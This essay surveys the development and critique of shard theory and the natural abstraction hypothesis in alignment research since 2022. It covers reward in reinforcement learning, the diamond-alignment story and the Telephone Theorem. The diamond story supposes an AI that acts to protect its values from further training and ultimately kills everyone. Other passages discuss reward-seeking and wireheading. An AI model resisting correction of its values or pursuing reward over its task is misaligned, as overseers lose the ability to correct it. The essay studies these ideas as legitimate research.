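# Shard theory and natural abstractions since 2022: what they produced, how they changed, and how they were judged

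## What the two programmes claimed in 2022

Shard theory and the natural abstraction programme are two theoretical approaches to AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue what their designers intend. Both took shape around 2022, mostly in essays on two linked online forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Shard theory is an account of how training shapes the values of a learning system, whether a person or a machine. Its main authors were Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. In the natural abstraction programme, John Wentworth, an independent researcher whom David Lorell later joined, set out to show that very different minds facing the same world form roughly the same concepts, and to find the mathematics that identifies those concepts.

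### Why human values are hard to specify

In AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview with the researcher Daniel Filan, Wentworth explained why he expected the obvious plan for alignment, telling the machine what people want, to fail. Suppose a chemist asks a very capable AI how to make an exotic material that takes enormous amounts of energy to produce. The chemist also wants the AI not to cover the earth in solar panels to get that energy, but probably won't think to say so, and the list of such unstated conditions is endless. People are also bad at reporting the preferences they do try to state. Wentworth's example was people who name kale salad as their favourite food. Telling the AI to keep its impact on the world small helps less than one might hope, since the chemist presumably wants the material to build new things, which would itself have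 a large impact.

A further difficulty is what Wentworth called the pointers problem. People care about things like trees, windows and friends, which are variables in their mental models of the world. The world itself consists of quantum fields, which were in nobody's model until the twentieth century. Wentworth therefore argued that a function assigning higher numbers to better states of the world, though a natural way to write down someone's values, has the wrong inputs.

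In statistics, a latent variable is one that a model uses to explain observations but that is not observed directly. A tree is a latent variable in a person's model of the world, because the eye receives only patterns of light and the mind explains them by supposing a tree. People value things like trees and friends, so human values are functions of the latent variables in human models. An AI has its own model, with its own set of concepts (its ontology), and the theory of rational choice doesn't guarantee that any variable in it matches the human "tree" or "friend". If none does, a goal written in human terms doesn't refer to anything in the AI's model.

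### How networks learn

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. For each new input, the network uses the same weights to compute new intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer until the last layer gives the output. Interpretability research tries to work out what the activations represent.

Training changes the weights. An algorithm scores the network's outputs on some examples, calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the score, and nudges every weight in the direction of improvement. In self-supervised learning the score measures how well the network predicts missing or upcoming parts of its data, so nobody has to label anything. In reinforcement learning the score comes from the results of actions. The network acts as a policy, a mapping from situations to probabilities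 of actions, and a reward function written by the designers attaches a number to what happens. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of this kind, the change to the weights after an action is

Δθ = α · R · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, πθ(a | s) is the probability the network gave action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and α sets the size of the step. The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more probable. A large reward moves the weights far in that direction, and a negative reward moves them the other way.

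### Reward as a cause, not a goal

Shard theory starts from the observation that R only multiplies the update in that formula, so the network need not represent R.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argued that agents trained by reinforcement learning will probably not come to value reward above everything else. A standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning to act so as "to maximize a numerical reward signal", and many people had inferred that a sufficiently clever system trained this way would want reward itself. They expected it to seize, sooner or later, whatever button delivers reward, an outcome known as wireheading. Turner used the term "reward optimizer" for the kind of agent he thought training would probably not produce, one that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. He also argued that a reward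 function is the wrong kind of thing to express how good an outcome is, because it mechanically schedules changes to a network.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. While the robot is working, the computations in its network are about trash and cans, so the updates strengthen dispositions like "if there is trash in the middle of the visual field, grab it". Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, since nothing in its history has strengthened button-pressing. If it is clever enough, it can also predict that pressing would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the trash where it is, which is a bad result by its present values. Turner thinks this is roughly why most people don't wirehead either.

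He took on two arguments for the opposite view. One appeals to convergence theorems, which prove that certain algorithms end up with the policy that collects the most reward. Value iteration, for instance, repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world carries a huge reward, that value eventually reaches the agent's current state, and the agent sets out to get the drug. But the proofs assume that the agent tries everything. A real agent that did so would soon die, and a capable one can choose not to try the drug.

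The other argument is that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that seek it. Turner replied that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that seek genetic fitness. He also pointed out that if an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for reaching the goal, reaching red things and getting reward. The selection argument therefore doesn't establish that the agent will seek reward. Turner did not claim that his example shows which of the three a network will learn.

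Turner's claim was also narrower than the essay's title suggests. He expected capable agents to pick up a weaker, secondary interest in reward, as people seem to, and he had not yet tried to analyse reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. In the first version, he wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. This is the popular one-line summary of the essay and a useful approximation, but in November 2022 he conceded that it is not true in general. He revised the essay to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. A note from September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

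### From rewards to shards

Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) built a theory of values on this view of reward in *Shard Theory*, a sequence of essays written with Charles Foster and Logan Smith. The central essay, by Pope and Turner, is about people. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises it as claiming that human values are shards, which are influences on decision-making that past reinforcement has formed and particular contexts activate. In CHAI's example, a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry fires, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as the decision to meet up or to tell a joke. After many such events, the person tends to choose things that friendship involves when they are around friends or thinking of them.

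Shard theory assumes that most of the brain learns from scratch within a lifetime, partly by predicting its own inputs, and that it also does something like reinforcement learning. On this view, the genome supplies reward circuits, learning rules and a few reflexes. It cannot supply a ready-made love of friends, because the place where a particular brain will represent the concept "friend" is not fixed in advance. These assumptions make the theory falsifiable. If evolution turned out to have built in most human values as specialised modules, shard theory would be wrong about the case it was designed for.

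A child learning to seek juice illustrates the process, which never requires the child to want reward. At first a parent puts juice in the baby's mouth, the sugar triggers reward, and whatever the baby was doing at the time (turning towards the pouch, swallowing) becomes a little more likely next time. Soon the baby has a crude reflex to reach for any pouch in view. The child is also learning to predict the world, and acquires the concept of a juice pouch as an object that still exists inside a closed fridge. Later rewards arrive while the child is using that concept, so the growing tendency comes to depend on it and no longer on a particular patch of colour. Once the child can plan, the juice shard affects which plans the child chooses, an influence that Pope and Turner describe as bidding. The shard raises the chance of plans that the child's model of the world predicts will end in juice,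 and may lower the chance of others. The same child may show no sign of the shard when far from any juice and absorbed in a game.

A reader commenting on one of Turner's later essays wrote the simplest version of this as a formula. For an observation o, the probabilities of the possible actions are

f(o) = softmax( Σᵢ aᵢ(o) · fᵢ(o) )

where fᵢ(o) is the list of scores that shard i gives to the actions, aᵢ(o) is how strongly the situation activates that shard, and softmax is a standard function that turns scores into probabilities. The dependence of aᵢ on the situation is what separates this from ordinary utility maximisation, in which one fixed scoring of outcomes governs every choice. The formula leaves out planning and memory, so it is a sketch of the idea and not the theory itself.

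### A worked plan: the diamond story

In October 2022, Turner applied shard theory to AI in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a deliberately detailed story in which plain methods produce an AI that makes a great many diamonds. He chose diamonds to set aside the complexity of human values while still asking whether designers can instil a chosen value at all. The AI kills everyone in the story, but the outcome counts as a success for this purpose because the AI has the value its designers chose.

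Turner's proposal starts with a large network that already has a concept of diamonds because it has learned about the world through self-supervised prediction and by imitating people. The trainers reward it for approaching a diamond. They also replace the diamond with other things (a sapphire, five chairs, a white shiny object) and penalise it for approaching those. "Diamond nearby" is one of the few concepts already active in the network that distinguish the rewarded cases from the penalised ones, so Turner expected the updates to build something like "if diamond, then approach". He expected other tendencies to form too, which he considered acceptable as long as the diamond shard was strong.

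The tasks get harder, with mazes and chess games that each end at a diamond. Reward therefore strengthens the diamond shard across a wide range of situations, but strengthens the maze shard only in mazes. Eventually the AI understands its own training and sees that further updates could make it care less about diamonds. That would mean fewer diamonds, so it acts to protect the value. Finally, its shards settle their conflicts in what Turner calls a values handshake. Passing up a hundred distant diamonds to look at one nearby serves the diamond-related shards badly overall, so the AI rewrites itself to follow a single stable set of goals, dominated by the strongest shards.

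Turner was clear that he was making up the details. He listed five open questions: whether the shard picture is right at all, how to ensure that the diamond concept forms, how to ensure that the diamond shard forms, how to get that shard to survive once the AI can reflect on itself, and how to avoid disaster when reflection changes the AI's understanding of what it is. He thought the questions about forming the concept and the shard concerned early training, which mattered for later research because it meant researchers could study them in existing, harmless models with interpretability tools. Beyond the analogy with people, he had little evidence in 2022 that the theory was true of machines. He mentioned some "weak-moderate" behavioural evidence from videos of game-playing agents that had learned the wrong goal, and left further evidence to experiments.

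The story also works only if the network's "diamond" means roughly what a person's "diamond" means, which shard theory alone cannot establish. Turner expected the meanings to match partly because of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth split the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims. The first is that a wide range of minds that develop under selection pressure in our world will converge on roughly the same abstractions. The second is that these are mostly the abstractions people already use. The third is that they come mostly from information that stays relevant at a distance, since most of the detail in any small chunk of the universe never reaches distant parts.

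A box of gas is the clearest case. Its molecules collide constantly, and collisions amplify error. Wentworth's rough rule for billiard balls was that each collision about doubles any uncertainty in a ball's direction. Thirty doublings multiply an error by a billion, enough to turn a nanometre into a metre. So even an observer who knows the position of every molecule very precisely will soon know nothing useful about where any of them is. In a sealed and insulated box, the collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume. Anyone who wants to predict the gas an hour from now can use those three numbers and gains nothing by recording more, so a physicist, an alien and a neural network would all end up with the same summary.

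Wentworth thinks everyday objects are like this too. A water bottle contains roughly a mole of particles, but six numbers describe its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. Those few numbers cover nearly everything about the bottle that matters to someone across the room.

Wentworth also argued from how fast children learn words. A baby can learn what "apple" means after seeing an apple and hearing the word once or twice. By his rough count, there are about 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples, and finding the right one by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. Babies must therefore have a short list of candidate concepts before anyone names them, and natural abstractions would explain where that list comes from. The argument establishes that learners have strong prior expectations about concepts. It is weaker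 evidence that a machine would have the same expectations, since babies share a brain design with the adults who invented the words.

### The Telephone Theorem

The mathematical core of the natural abstractions programme in 2022 was a result from Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem*, published in late 2021. The name comes from the children's game in which a whispered message passes down a line of players. By the end the message is usually gone, although its length may survive because each player passes it on fairly reliably. According to the theorem, when information passes through a long enough series of stages, anything that the later stages do not conserve almost perfectly is lost.

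*Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, a later write-up, treats the stages as a sequence of random variables, M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …. Each variable has finitely many values and depends only on the one before it. The mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) measures how much knowing stage n reduces uncertainty about the original message.

1. Processing a signal can never add information about its source, so I(M₀; Mₙ) can only fall or stay level as n grows.
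2. It cannot drop below zero, so it approaches some limit.
3. Close to the limit each further stage loses almost nothing. In the ideal case, where a stage loses exactly nothing, any two values mₙ and mₙ₊₁ that can occur together must support the same conclusions about the start: P(M₀ | mₙ) = P(M₀ | mₙ₊₁).
4. Call that shared conclusion f. Then fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1. This is a deterministic constraint between neighbouring stages, and it carries everything that either of them reveals about M₀.

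A conservation law is exactly such a constraint. For the gas, the stages are snapshots of all the molecules at successive moments, and the constraints are the fixed energy, molecule count and volume. For a hot toaster and a thermometer across the kitchen, the stages are layers of air. Physics is local, so whatever is inside a closed surface affects the outside only by way of the surface, and one can draw such surfaces one around another as far out as one likes. (The technical name for a boundary of this kind is a Markov blanket.)

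Perfect constraints are rare outside physics textbooks, and the theorem would be of little use if it needed them at every stage. Wentworth showed that it doesn't, with an example about string. Cut two new pieces to match the length of an old one, with a small random error of variance σ² in each, and throw the old piece away. Then do the same for each of the two, then for each of the four, and so on. No single piece stays faithful to the original. But the average length of a generation drifts by variance σ²/2 at the first copying, σ²/4 at the second, σ²/8 at the third, and the total never exceeds σ². However many generations pass, the average is still as good as one slightly noisy measurement of the original string. Averages over many noisy copies can therefore act as near-perfect constraints, which is how Wentworth hoped to get from gases to a world where information about most things exists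 in many places at once. (His later formalism, natural latents, makes this redundancy part of the definition.)

The theorem describes the world without modelling any minds, and Wentworth said in the interview that his mathematics did not yet address which agents would converge. He argued informally that an agent can affect distant things only through information that travels, so its concepts should track that information. He admitted that usefulness alone doesn't guarantee this, because a system could scramble its inputs, compute on the scrambled version, unscramble the result, and behave perfectly with nothing recognisable inside. He expected training to favour solutions that keep working when the data or the weights shift a little, and conjectured that this rules out the scrambled ones. He also said that the framework, which is built on probabilities, could not handle mathematical concepts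 such as a group, though those are surely natural if any concepts are. One reader commented under the original post that the mathematics looked close to tautological.

### Retarget the search

If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, it suggests a simpler way to align an AI than most proposals offer. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) argued that alignment proposals tend to describe an overcomplicated scheme and then mention that it works much better with great interpretability tools. Wentworth thought that with tools that good, one could drop the scheme.

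The proposal, which Wentworth called retargeting the search, makes two assumptions. First, one of the AI's own concepts must match a good target, such as human values or what the user intends. Natural abstraction is the reason to expect this. Second, the AI must have developed a general-purpose search process, a component that takes in a description of any goal and works out how to reach it. Developers would then find both in the network and rewire it so that the target concept becomes the input to the search process. This is like changing the destination in a car's navigation system without touching the part that plans routes.

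The plan is appealing because nobody has to define human values. The AI has already learned a concept of them in order to predict people, and the developers only need to locate it. But the plan offers little if the tools are only decent, or if the network's problem-solving can't be separated into a goal and a search.

### Where the two programmes meet

Turner would give an AI its goal through a well-chosen course of rewards, while Wentworth would edit the goal in directly. Wentworth's retargeting requires the trained network to hold its goal in one place. In shard theory, there may be no such place for much of training, only many influences that switch on and off with the situation. Turner's diamond story does, however, give the AI a shared planner early on and a unified set of goals at the end.

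The two programmes agreed, however, that a mind's values are expressed in the concepts it has learned. The pointers problem applies this claim to people, and the diamond story applies it to a network in training. If the claim is right, the structure of those concepts determines whether anyone can find a value in a machine or put one there. If a network's closest equivalent of "diamond" covers shiny stones in general, Turner's rewards will train the network to seek shiny stones, and Wentworth's edit will point a powerful search process at them. Turner cited one outside study as evidence that learning is regular enough for this to go well. It found that neural networks with different designs learn the examples in standard datasets in a similar order, but this doesn't show that the networks end up with the same concepts.

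### What each programme undertook to show

Shard theory's authors committed themselves in 2022 to claims that later work could check:

- Reinforcement learning mostly gives agents goals that went along with reward in training, and the pursuit of reward itself is at most a secondary motive.
- Trained networks contain several decision influences that different situations activate, and interpretability tools can find them in existing models.
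- The choice of rewards and training situations determines which values form, predictably enough for designers to instil one they have picked.
- Lessons about early training in small models carry over to much larger ones.

Wentworth's programme promised the following:

- Different kinds of minds, including neural networks, converge on largely the same concepts, and these are mostly the human ones.
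- There is a mathematical definition of abstraction that agrees with intuition on water bottles and on Shannon's measure of information alike.
- With that mathematics in hand, researchers can look inside a network and identify its natural concepts.
- Given good enough tools, developers can align an AI by pointing its search process at one of those concepts.

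## The first outside reviews, 2022–2023

Turner's diamond story was detailed enough for critics to attack particular steps, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) soon did. In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022), Soares argued that the training Turner described would probably not produce a diamond-seeking AI, and that researchers would learn little from it even if it did.

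### Would a diamond shard survive?

Soares first argued that an AI whose training is all about diamonds never learns to think, so the result is a dim robot that steers towards diamonds. Making it clever, he wrote, requires environments where thinking helps it succeed, and rewards there will strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied in the comments that his curriculum already included such tasks, each with a diamond at the end, and agreed that other shards would form along the way. He also suggested that reinforcement learning might take an AI beyond the people it had imitated by changing when it uses each skill it already has. He compared this to simple linear formulas, which often predict better than human experts, perhaps because experts know which facts matter but weigh them badly.

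Soares also expected the AI to pick up the wrong goals, such as glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, or being near diamonds. Turner asked why these would replace the diamond goal rather than accompany it. He conceded that a badly formed diamond shard was one of the main ways he expected the story to fail, though he thought fairly simple changes to the training might prevent it. Neither had experimental evidence for his view.

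Soares's main objection was that people have conflicting values, and which ones remain after reflection depends on how they reflect. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, yet some could drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, such a person might decide to care more about distant people or less about nearby ones. The stronger impulse doesn't always win. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group, feel faintly uneasy about it, and eventually decide the unease was right. An AI with a diamond shard and many other shards could therefore end up valuing something other than diamonds.

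Turner's answer relied on the step in his story where the AI protects its own values. If the AI already bases most of its decisions on diamonds when it starts to reflect, he argued, it will reject any new goal that produces none. He also distinguished two kinds of conflict. A taste for mocking outsiders directly opposes kindness, so a stronger, more reflective kindness shard may remove it. A shard for diamonds and a shard for staples compete only for materials, such as comets, and can bargain over how to divide them. Turner still called Soares's worry live and legitimate.

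This reply defends the last step of the story and assumes the earlier ones. Soares doubted that a strong shard for real diamonds would exist by then, and the reply doesn't show that it would. One commenter pointed out that a shard can dominate everyday behaviour and still have little influence over the AI's thinking about itself. The commenter feels an urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, but doesn't regard ice cream as morally valuable and plans around the urge. By analogy, the shards that survive reflection might be those most involved in planning, such as one for doing science or one for gaining power. Another commenter answered that reflection is a situation like any other, so trainers could reward the AI for reaching pro-diamond conclusions there too. Nobody knew how active a shard trained in mazes would be during self-reflection, which is an empirical question.

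The commenters also argued about whether human evolution supports Soares. One said that evolution gave people a jumble of drives rather than a single wish to spread their genes, and asked whether people stop having children as they become smarter and more powerful. Another replied that people with more education and income do tend to have smaller families, and that a birth rate below replacement eventually leads to no descendants. The first commenter answered that this falls far short of MIRI's prediction that an AI trained to care about people would end up not caring about them at all.

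Finally, Soares said that Turner had changed the problem. MIRI had posed the "diamond maximizer" as a challenge to build a system that definitely optimises for one simple thing, even with unlimited computing power, because solving it would teach researchers how to aim a mind at a target. Turner agreed that he was not solving that problem, and thought it was a bad one to choose. In December 2022 he added a note to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* saying that the story does not aim at a maximizer, and that getting an AI to settle on one quantity to maximize seems "extremely hard and anti-natural". He also denied that a useful method must explain the mind it produces, arguing that deep learning was good advice for solving computer vision even though nobody who gave that advice could have written the resulting features by hand.

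Another critic on the forum thought the plan might well work, but asked how anyone could know beforehand. The story left open many choices about the network, the rewards and the order of tasks, and depended on most reasonable choices working. Which choices look reasonable depends on how the builders think about the problem, so a method can work under every variation they consider and still fail under one they haven't thought of. Turner had listed several of the same open questions himself, but the critic wanted evidence, which further argument about diamonds could not supply.

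### Nine theses and no definition

Some reviewers had difficulty working out what shard theory claimed. *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, by a reader with a background in reinforcement learning and computational neuroscience, called the theory "slightly esoteric and confusing". Another reader thought the central essay would lose very little if the word "shard" were replaced with "value". In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, Leon Lang argued that it is a mistake to ask whether one agrees with shard theory, because it is a set of related claims that people should judge one by one.

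In December 2022, Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher outside Turner and Pope's group, summarized shard theory in nine theses and gave his opinion of each.

| Thesis, as Chan stated it in substance | Chan's opinion |
|---|---|
| 1. Shards are a good model of what agents consist of | Agents need finer models, but shards may be the wrong level |
| 2. Shards mostly care about concepts in the agent's world model | Clever agents do have world models |
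| 3. Active shards bid for plans, in ways that reinforcement has shaped | The theory leaves open what a bid is and how bids combine |
| 4. The reward function is a poor model of what the agent pursues | It is a decent first approximation |
| 5. The more agent-like shards will seize power | Agency should grow, perhaps by shards merging |
| 6. Values depend heavily on the course of training and little on the network's design | Some dependence on training is likely; he was confused about design |
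| 7. Designers can reliably shape final values through the schedule of rewards | Possible in principle, hard in practice |
| 8. Learning a goal other than the intended one is not a separate problem for alignment | Treating it separately is still useful |
| 9. The theory describes how human values form | It didn't match his own experience; he deferred to specialists |

Chan had some evidence on the sixth and seventh theses, from small networks that researchers had trained to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). These networks solve the task with waves of a few particular frequencies. One small transformer, the type of network behind language models, used three to five frequencies, while a plainer network with a similar number of weights used up to fifty. The network's design therefore affected the solution a great deal, and so did chance. When Chan trained the same transformer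 four times on identical data, changing only the random starting weights, three runs settled on four frequencies and one on three, and the frequencies differed between runs. Learning to add is very different from learning values, so this doesn't refute the theory. But if designers can't predict which frequencies a tiny network will use, they have some reason to doubt that they can predict which values a large one will learn.

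On the fourth thesis, Chan disagreed with the founding argument about reward. He argued that as an AI trains on more kinds of task, fewer things always go along with reward. An agent pursuing an imperfect stand-in will sometimes miss reward, so training will favour agents that pursue reward directly. Steven Byrnes objected that programmers don't want this and will adjust the training to avoid it, and that an AI with foresight could help by avoiding reward buttons, as Turner's trash-collecting robot does. Chan replied that the programmers would judge their adjustments by some second measure, so they would be selecting for that as well. By the end they agreed that reward-seeking was possible but not inevitable, though Chan still thought it quite likely.

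Turner attacked the premise that training selects for maximum reward. The algorithm updates a network based only on what the network actually did. If a StarCraft-playing network could get a million points by exploiting a glitch that takes three hundred precise actions, but never stumbles on the sequence, training never strengthens it. Training also can't select directly for behaviour that isn't observed during training, just as someone hiring a dog-sitter can't see what the sitter will do alone in the house. Turner put the chance that agents end up deciding mainly by something very close to reward at around 2 to 5 per cent, and the chance that they value reward for its own sake at least somewhat at about 60 per cent. The second estimate gives the idea much more credence than the title of his reward essay suggests. His glitch example defeats the strong claim that training always finds reward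 maximisers, but it has less force against Chan's weaker claim, which requires only that broad training make stand-ins for reward unreliable.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller also objected to the ninth thesis on genetic grounds. He argued that many human values are substantially heritable, which contradicts a theory in which values form through learning. Turner had replied to similar criticism that a trait can be heritable without being ready-made in the genome. Mathematical ability appears to be heritable, for example, though there was little selection pressure for built-in mathematics. Genes might instead affect how well certain parts of the brain learn. This reply removes the contradiction, but it also makes the theory hard to test with heritability studies.

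Chan's most basic complaint was that the theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one from a description of an agent. He asked for a formal model, even a toy one, and for experiments to look for shards inside small game-playing networks. But he praised the authors' ambition and expected good work from them. Soares gave Chan a $3,000 prize for the write-up.

### Heuristics and agents

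Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, was harsher in a later exchange. He wrote that shard theory is "not a theory, or even a hypothesis", and that it mostly restates machine-learning researchers' default assumption that a neural network is a set of heuristics. The charge of unoriginality had come up before. When Chan distinguished shard theory from models in which a mind consists of "subagents", a writer who had earlier published a series on subagents pointed out that his own model already had competing bids whose success depended on past reinforcement, and Chan accepted the correction.

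On substance, Ngo complained that shard theory's supporters were neglecting the most interesting question their idea raised, which was how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. The founding essay estimated that most shards are optimisers only in the sense that a thermostat or a bacterium is. Ngo wanted an account of the range between a heuristic and an agent, showing how simple parts combine into larger ones that pursue goals more and more systematically. For example, a person who cares about others in many separate ways may come to organise those feelings into a strict utilitarian morality. Ngo thought the supporters neglected this question because they were determined to refute the picture of the AI as a rational maximiser.

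Another researcher in the same thread liked the theory better but saw the same gap. It was already unclear how crude heuristics turn into a dangerous rational agent, and the researcher argued that shard theory raises the same question about the shards inside the agent. The theory begins with rules like "if a diamond is near, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate with one another, without explaining how the rules become such shards.

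Turner replied that he had always taken "a set of heuristics" to mean an ensemble of shallow statistical functions. He used "shards" to mean interlocking heuristics from which intelligence and agency are gradually built. He pointed to a further step in the founding essay's juice example, in which a baby who already grabs any juice in view happens to turn round, sees some and drinks it. Reinforcement then strengthens the turn as well as the grab, and ties the turn to the baby's knowledge that there is juice behind it. After many such events, the baby has chains of actions that depend on a model of the room, and a crude planner can grow out of these. Reinforcement also discourages the baby from dithering between the juice and a friendly adult.

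The example shows how two heuristics can join up, and it answers the criticism that shards are shallow. It doesn't cover negotiation or a unified set of goals, and Turner agreed that a substantial gap remained. He was trying to write pseudocode for how a shard-based agent might plan reflectively, but by then he had largely turned from theory to experiments. Ngo's objection was about the theory's content, and finding several context-dependent influences in a network would not answer it, because the default view he described also predicts them.

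### What the theorems on abstraction proved

Natural abstraction had more mathematics behind it than shard theory, and its critics spent much of their time working out what the mathematics established. In 2023 Chan, Lang and Erik Jenner published a long critique, after discussing their understanding with Wentworth in person and showing him a draft. As with shard theory, the first task was to separate the claims. They took it as background that the universe allows good summaries, and distinguished two hypotheses that readers often treated as one.

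One is the universality hypothesis, that most minds learn similar abstractions. It has four parts:

- Most minds keep subsets of the same small body of information. One observer of a turning gear may track its speed and another its temperature, but neither tracks the thermal jiggling of a particular atom.
- The abstractions are roughly discrete. Minds use rotational speed ω and temperature T, and not one of the endless mixtures of the form ω^α · T^β.
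- General-purpose minds can learn each other's abstractions, as someone who has never seen snow quickly learns the concept on meeting it.
- People and machine-learning models both belong to this class of minds.

The other is the redundant information hypothesis, the proposal that natural abstractions depend only on information that many parts of a system carry at once. Any small patch of the gear reveals the gear's rotational speed, but not the velocity of a single atom far from that patch. Most information, like the positions of the molecules in the box of gas, is not redundant.

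Wentworth formalized redundancy in two ways. In the first, he picks one of the variables X₁, …, X_N at random, replaces its value with a fresh draw that depends only on the current values of the others, and repeats this indefinitely. Any information that the result X^∞ still carries about the starting values X⁰ must have been stored in more than one place, so the amount of redundant information is the mutual information I(X⁰; X^∞). In the second, he looks for the smallest latent variable Λ that makes the X's independent of one another once its value is known. "Smallest" means that any other latent with the same property contains everything Λ reveals about the X's.

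The critics wrote out formal proofs of two results, the Telephone Theorem and Wentworth's generalisation of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. The second concerns sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep everything the data reveal about some underlying parameters. If a large, sparsely connected system has a sufficient statistic with far fewer numbers than the system has variables, then all but a small share of its variables follow a convenient exponential form. The critics' appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, explains that Wentworth wanted to use this theorem to show that natural abstractions also have that form. But he told the critics that his proof of the connection had failed, and that he thought the claim about natural abstractions had an 80 per cent chance of being false. The links between redundancy, minimal latents and information at a distance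 had only proof sketches.

None of these results directly supports the universality hypothesis, since none models a mind. The critics therefore rejected Wentworth's estimate that the core theory was 80 per cent "nailed down". They also disputed his claim to have basically proved that distant parts of the world have low-dimensional summaries, because the theorems don't address the number of dimensions. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited, and that physics had led him to treat "deterministic" as if it implied "low-dimensional". The theorems added little reason to believe in natural abstractions, although examples like the gear were still fair grounds for doing so and had largely persuaded the critics too.

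### Gaps in the theory

One gap was about representation. Wentworth had already granted that a system might compute on scrambled inputs. The critics added that information theory counts the scrambled version as containing everything the original does, even if the scrambling is practically impossible to undo. The scrambled version would be useless to anyone looking for the concept inside the system. To help with alignment, "learning the same abstraction" has to mean that people can translate between the two versions with reasonable effort, which Wentworth's definitions didn't require. He agreed, and said that this problem had been his main work for the past month.

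Another gap was that redundancy depends on the choice of variables. If two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero, their positions share redundant information, because either one reveals the side. That redundancy can vanish when the pair is described by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, as physicists also do. Wentworth replied that physics is local, so variables that mix distant patches of space are unnatural, while relabelling within a patch does no harm. The critics answered that a centre of mass seems a reasonable variable. A physicist who commented had met the same problem in defining branches of the quantum wavefunction, where several researchers also appeal to locality. This suggests that Wentworth's answer is serious, but he had not yet proved a theorem to support it.

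The third gap was that the theorems hold only in infinite limits. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but its effects are entirely undetectable in another galaxy. Interesting abstractions mostly involve intermediate distances, which the Telephone Theorem does not cover. Wentworth agreed with this too, and admitted that the finite case had turned out harder than he had expected. More mathematics could in principle close this gap, and he later tried to do so with natural latents, whose definition includes error terms.

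In April, September and December 2021, Wentworth sounded optimistic about running tests soon, but almost two years after he announced the project there had been no major experiment. Work by others on whether networks learn the same things had given mixed results. Image networks often develop similar internal circuits, but one recent study of networks trained on algebraic tasks found different representations, learned in different orders, even with the same design and the same order of data. Wentworth mentioned some simple checks he had run on networks that recognise handwritten digits. He said that he ran experiments when he could learn something about the right answer from them, and that for the details still in doubt it was hard to know whether a test measured the right thing. This is a sensible reason to delay a particular test, but it left outsiders with very little evidence. One reader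 added that the word "most" in "most minds" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a believer can dismiss any mismatch as an exception.

Wentworth disagreed more openly about interpretability. The critics thought researchers could work out what a network's internal variables mean by understanding its inputs and tracing its circuits. Wentworth answered that a neural network already is a circuit with inputs people understand, so if those were enough, the problem would already be solved. The method had worked for edge detectors and other small circuits but broke down in the later layers of vision networks. The critics accepted this but remained unsure how a theory of abstraction would do better in practice.

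Much of this came from a disagreement over rigour. Wentworth said that he added formality only when he thought he had found the right kind, and that academic habits reward defensible work over true work. The critics sympathised but thought more precision would get him to true results faster.

### Soares on windows and summaries

Soares had studied the same theorems, partly by questioning Wentworth during a trip they shared of about 36 hours. Unlike most of the other critics, he shared Wentworth's ambition and had worked on it himself at MIRI. In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023), he praised Wentworth's intuitions but found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" when he looked closely. He considered Chan, Lang and Jenner's critique better than his own.

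His clearest example came from another part of Wentworth's work, the claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents. A trader offers a market of two people a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The trader then offers the reverse, and Bob refuses. If they had accepted both deals, each would be $2 better off, so Wentworth concluded that a system can pass up guaranteed gains without having inconsistent preferences. Soares answered that sufficiently capable people would take both deals, or take one and share the proceeds, or sign a contract in advance. Wentworth came to agree during the conversation.

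On abstraction, Soares focused on a theorem about the resampling process. According to the theorem, once everything that resampling conserves is known, any other finite summary of the system gives less and less information about variables further along an infinite sequence. Soares tried to find a counterexample by repeating one variable and learned that the variables all had to be different, so the theorem needs infinitely many of them. He then built an infinite example in which the answer differed from the limit of the answers for larger and larger finite systems. This is a serious defect if natural abstractions are meant to explain the concept of a window, because there are only finitely many windows. Soares observed that physicists often use equations that work in finite cases but break down at infinity, and that Wentworth had the opposite problem.

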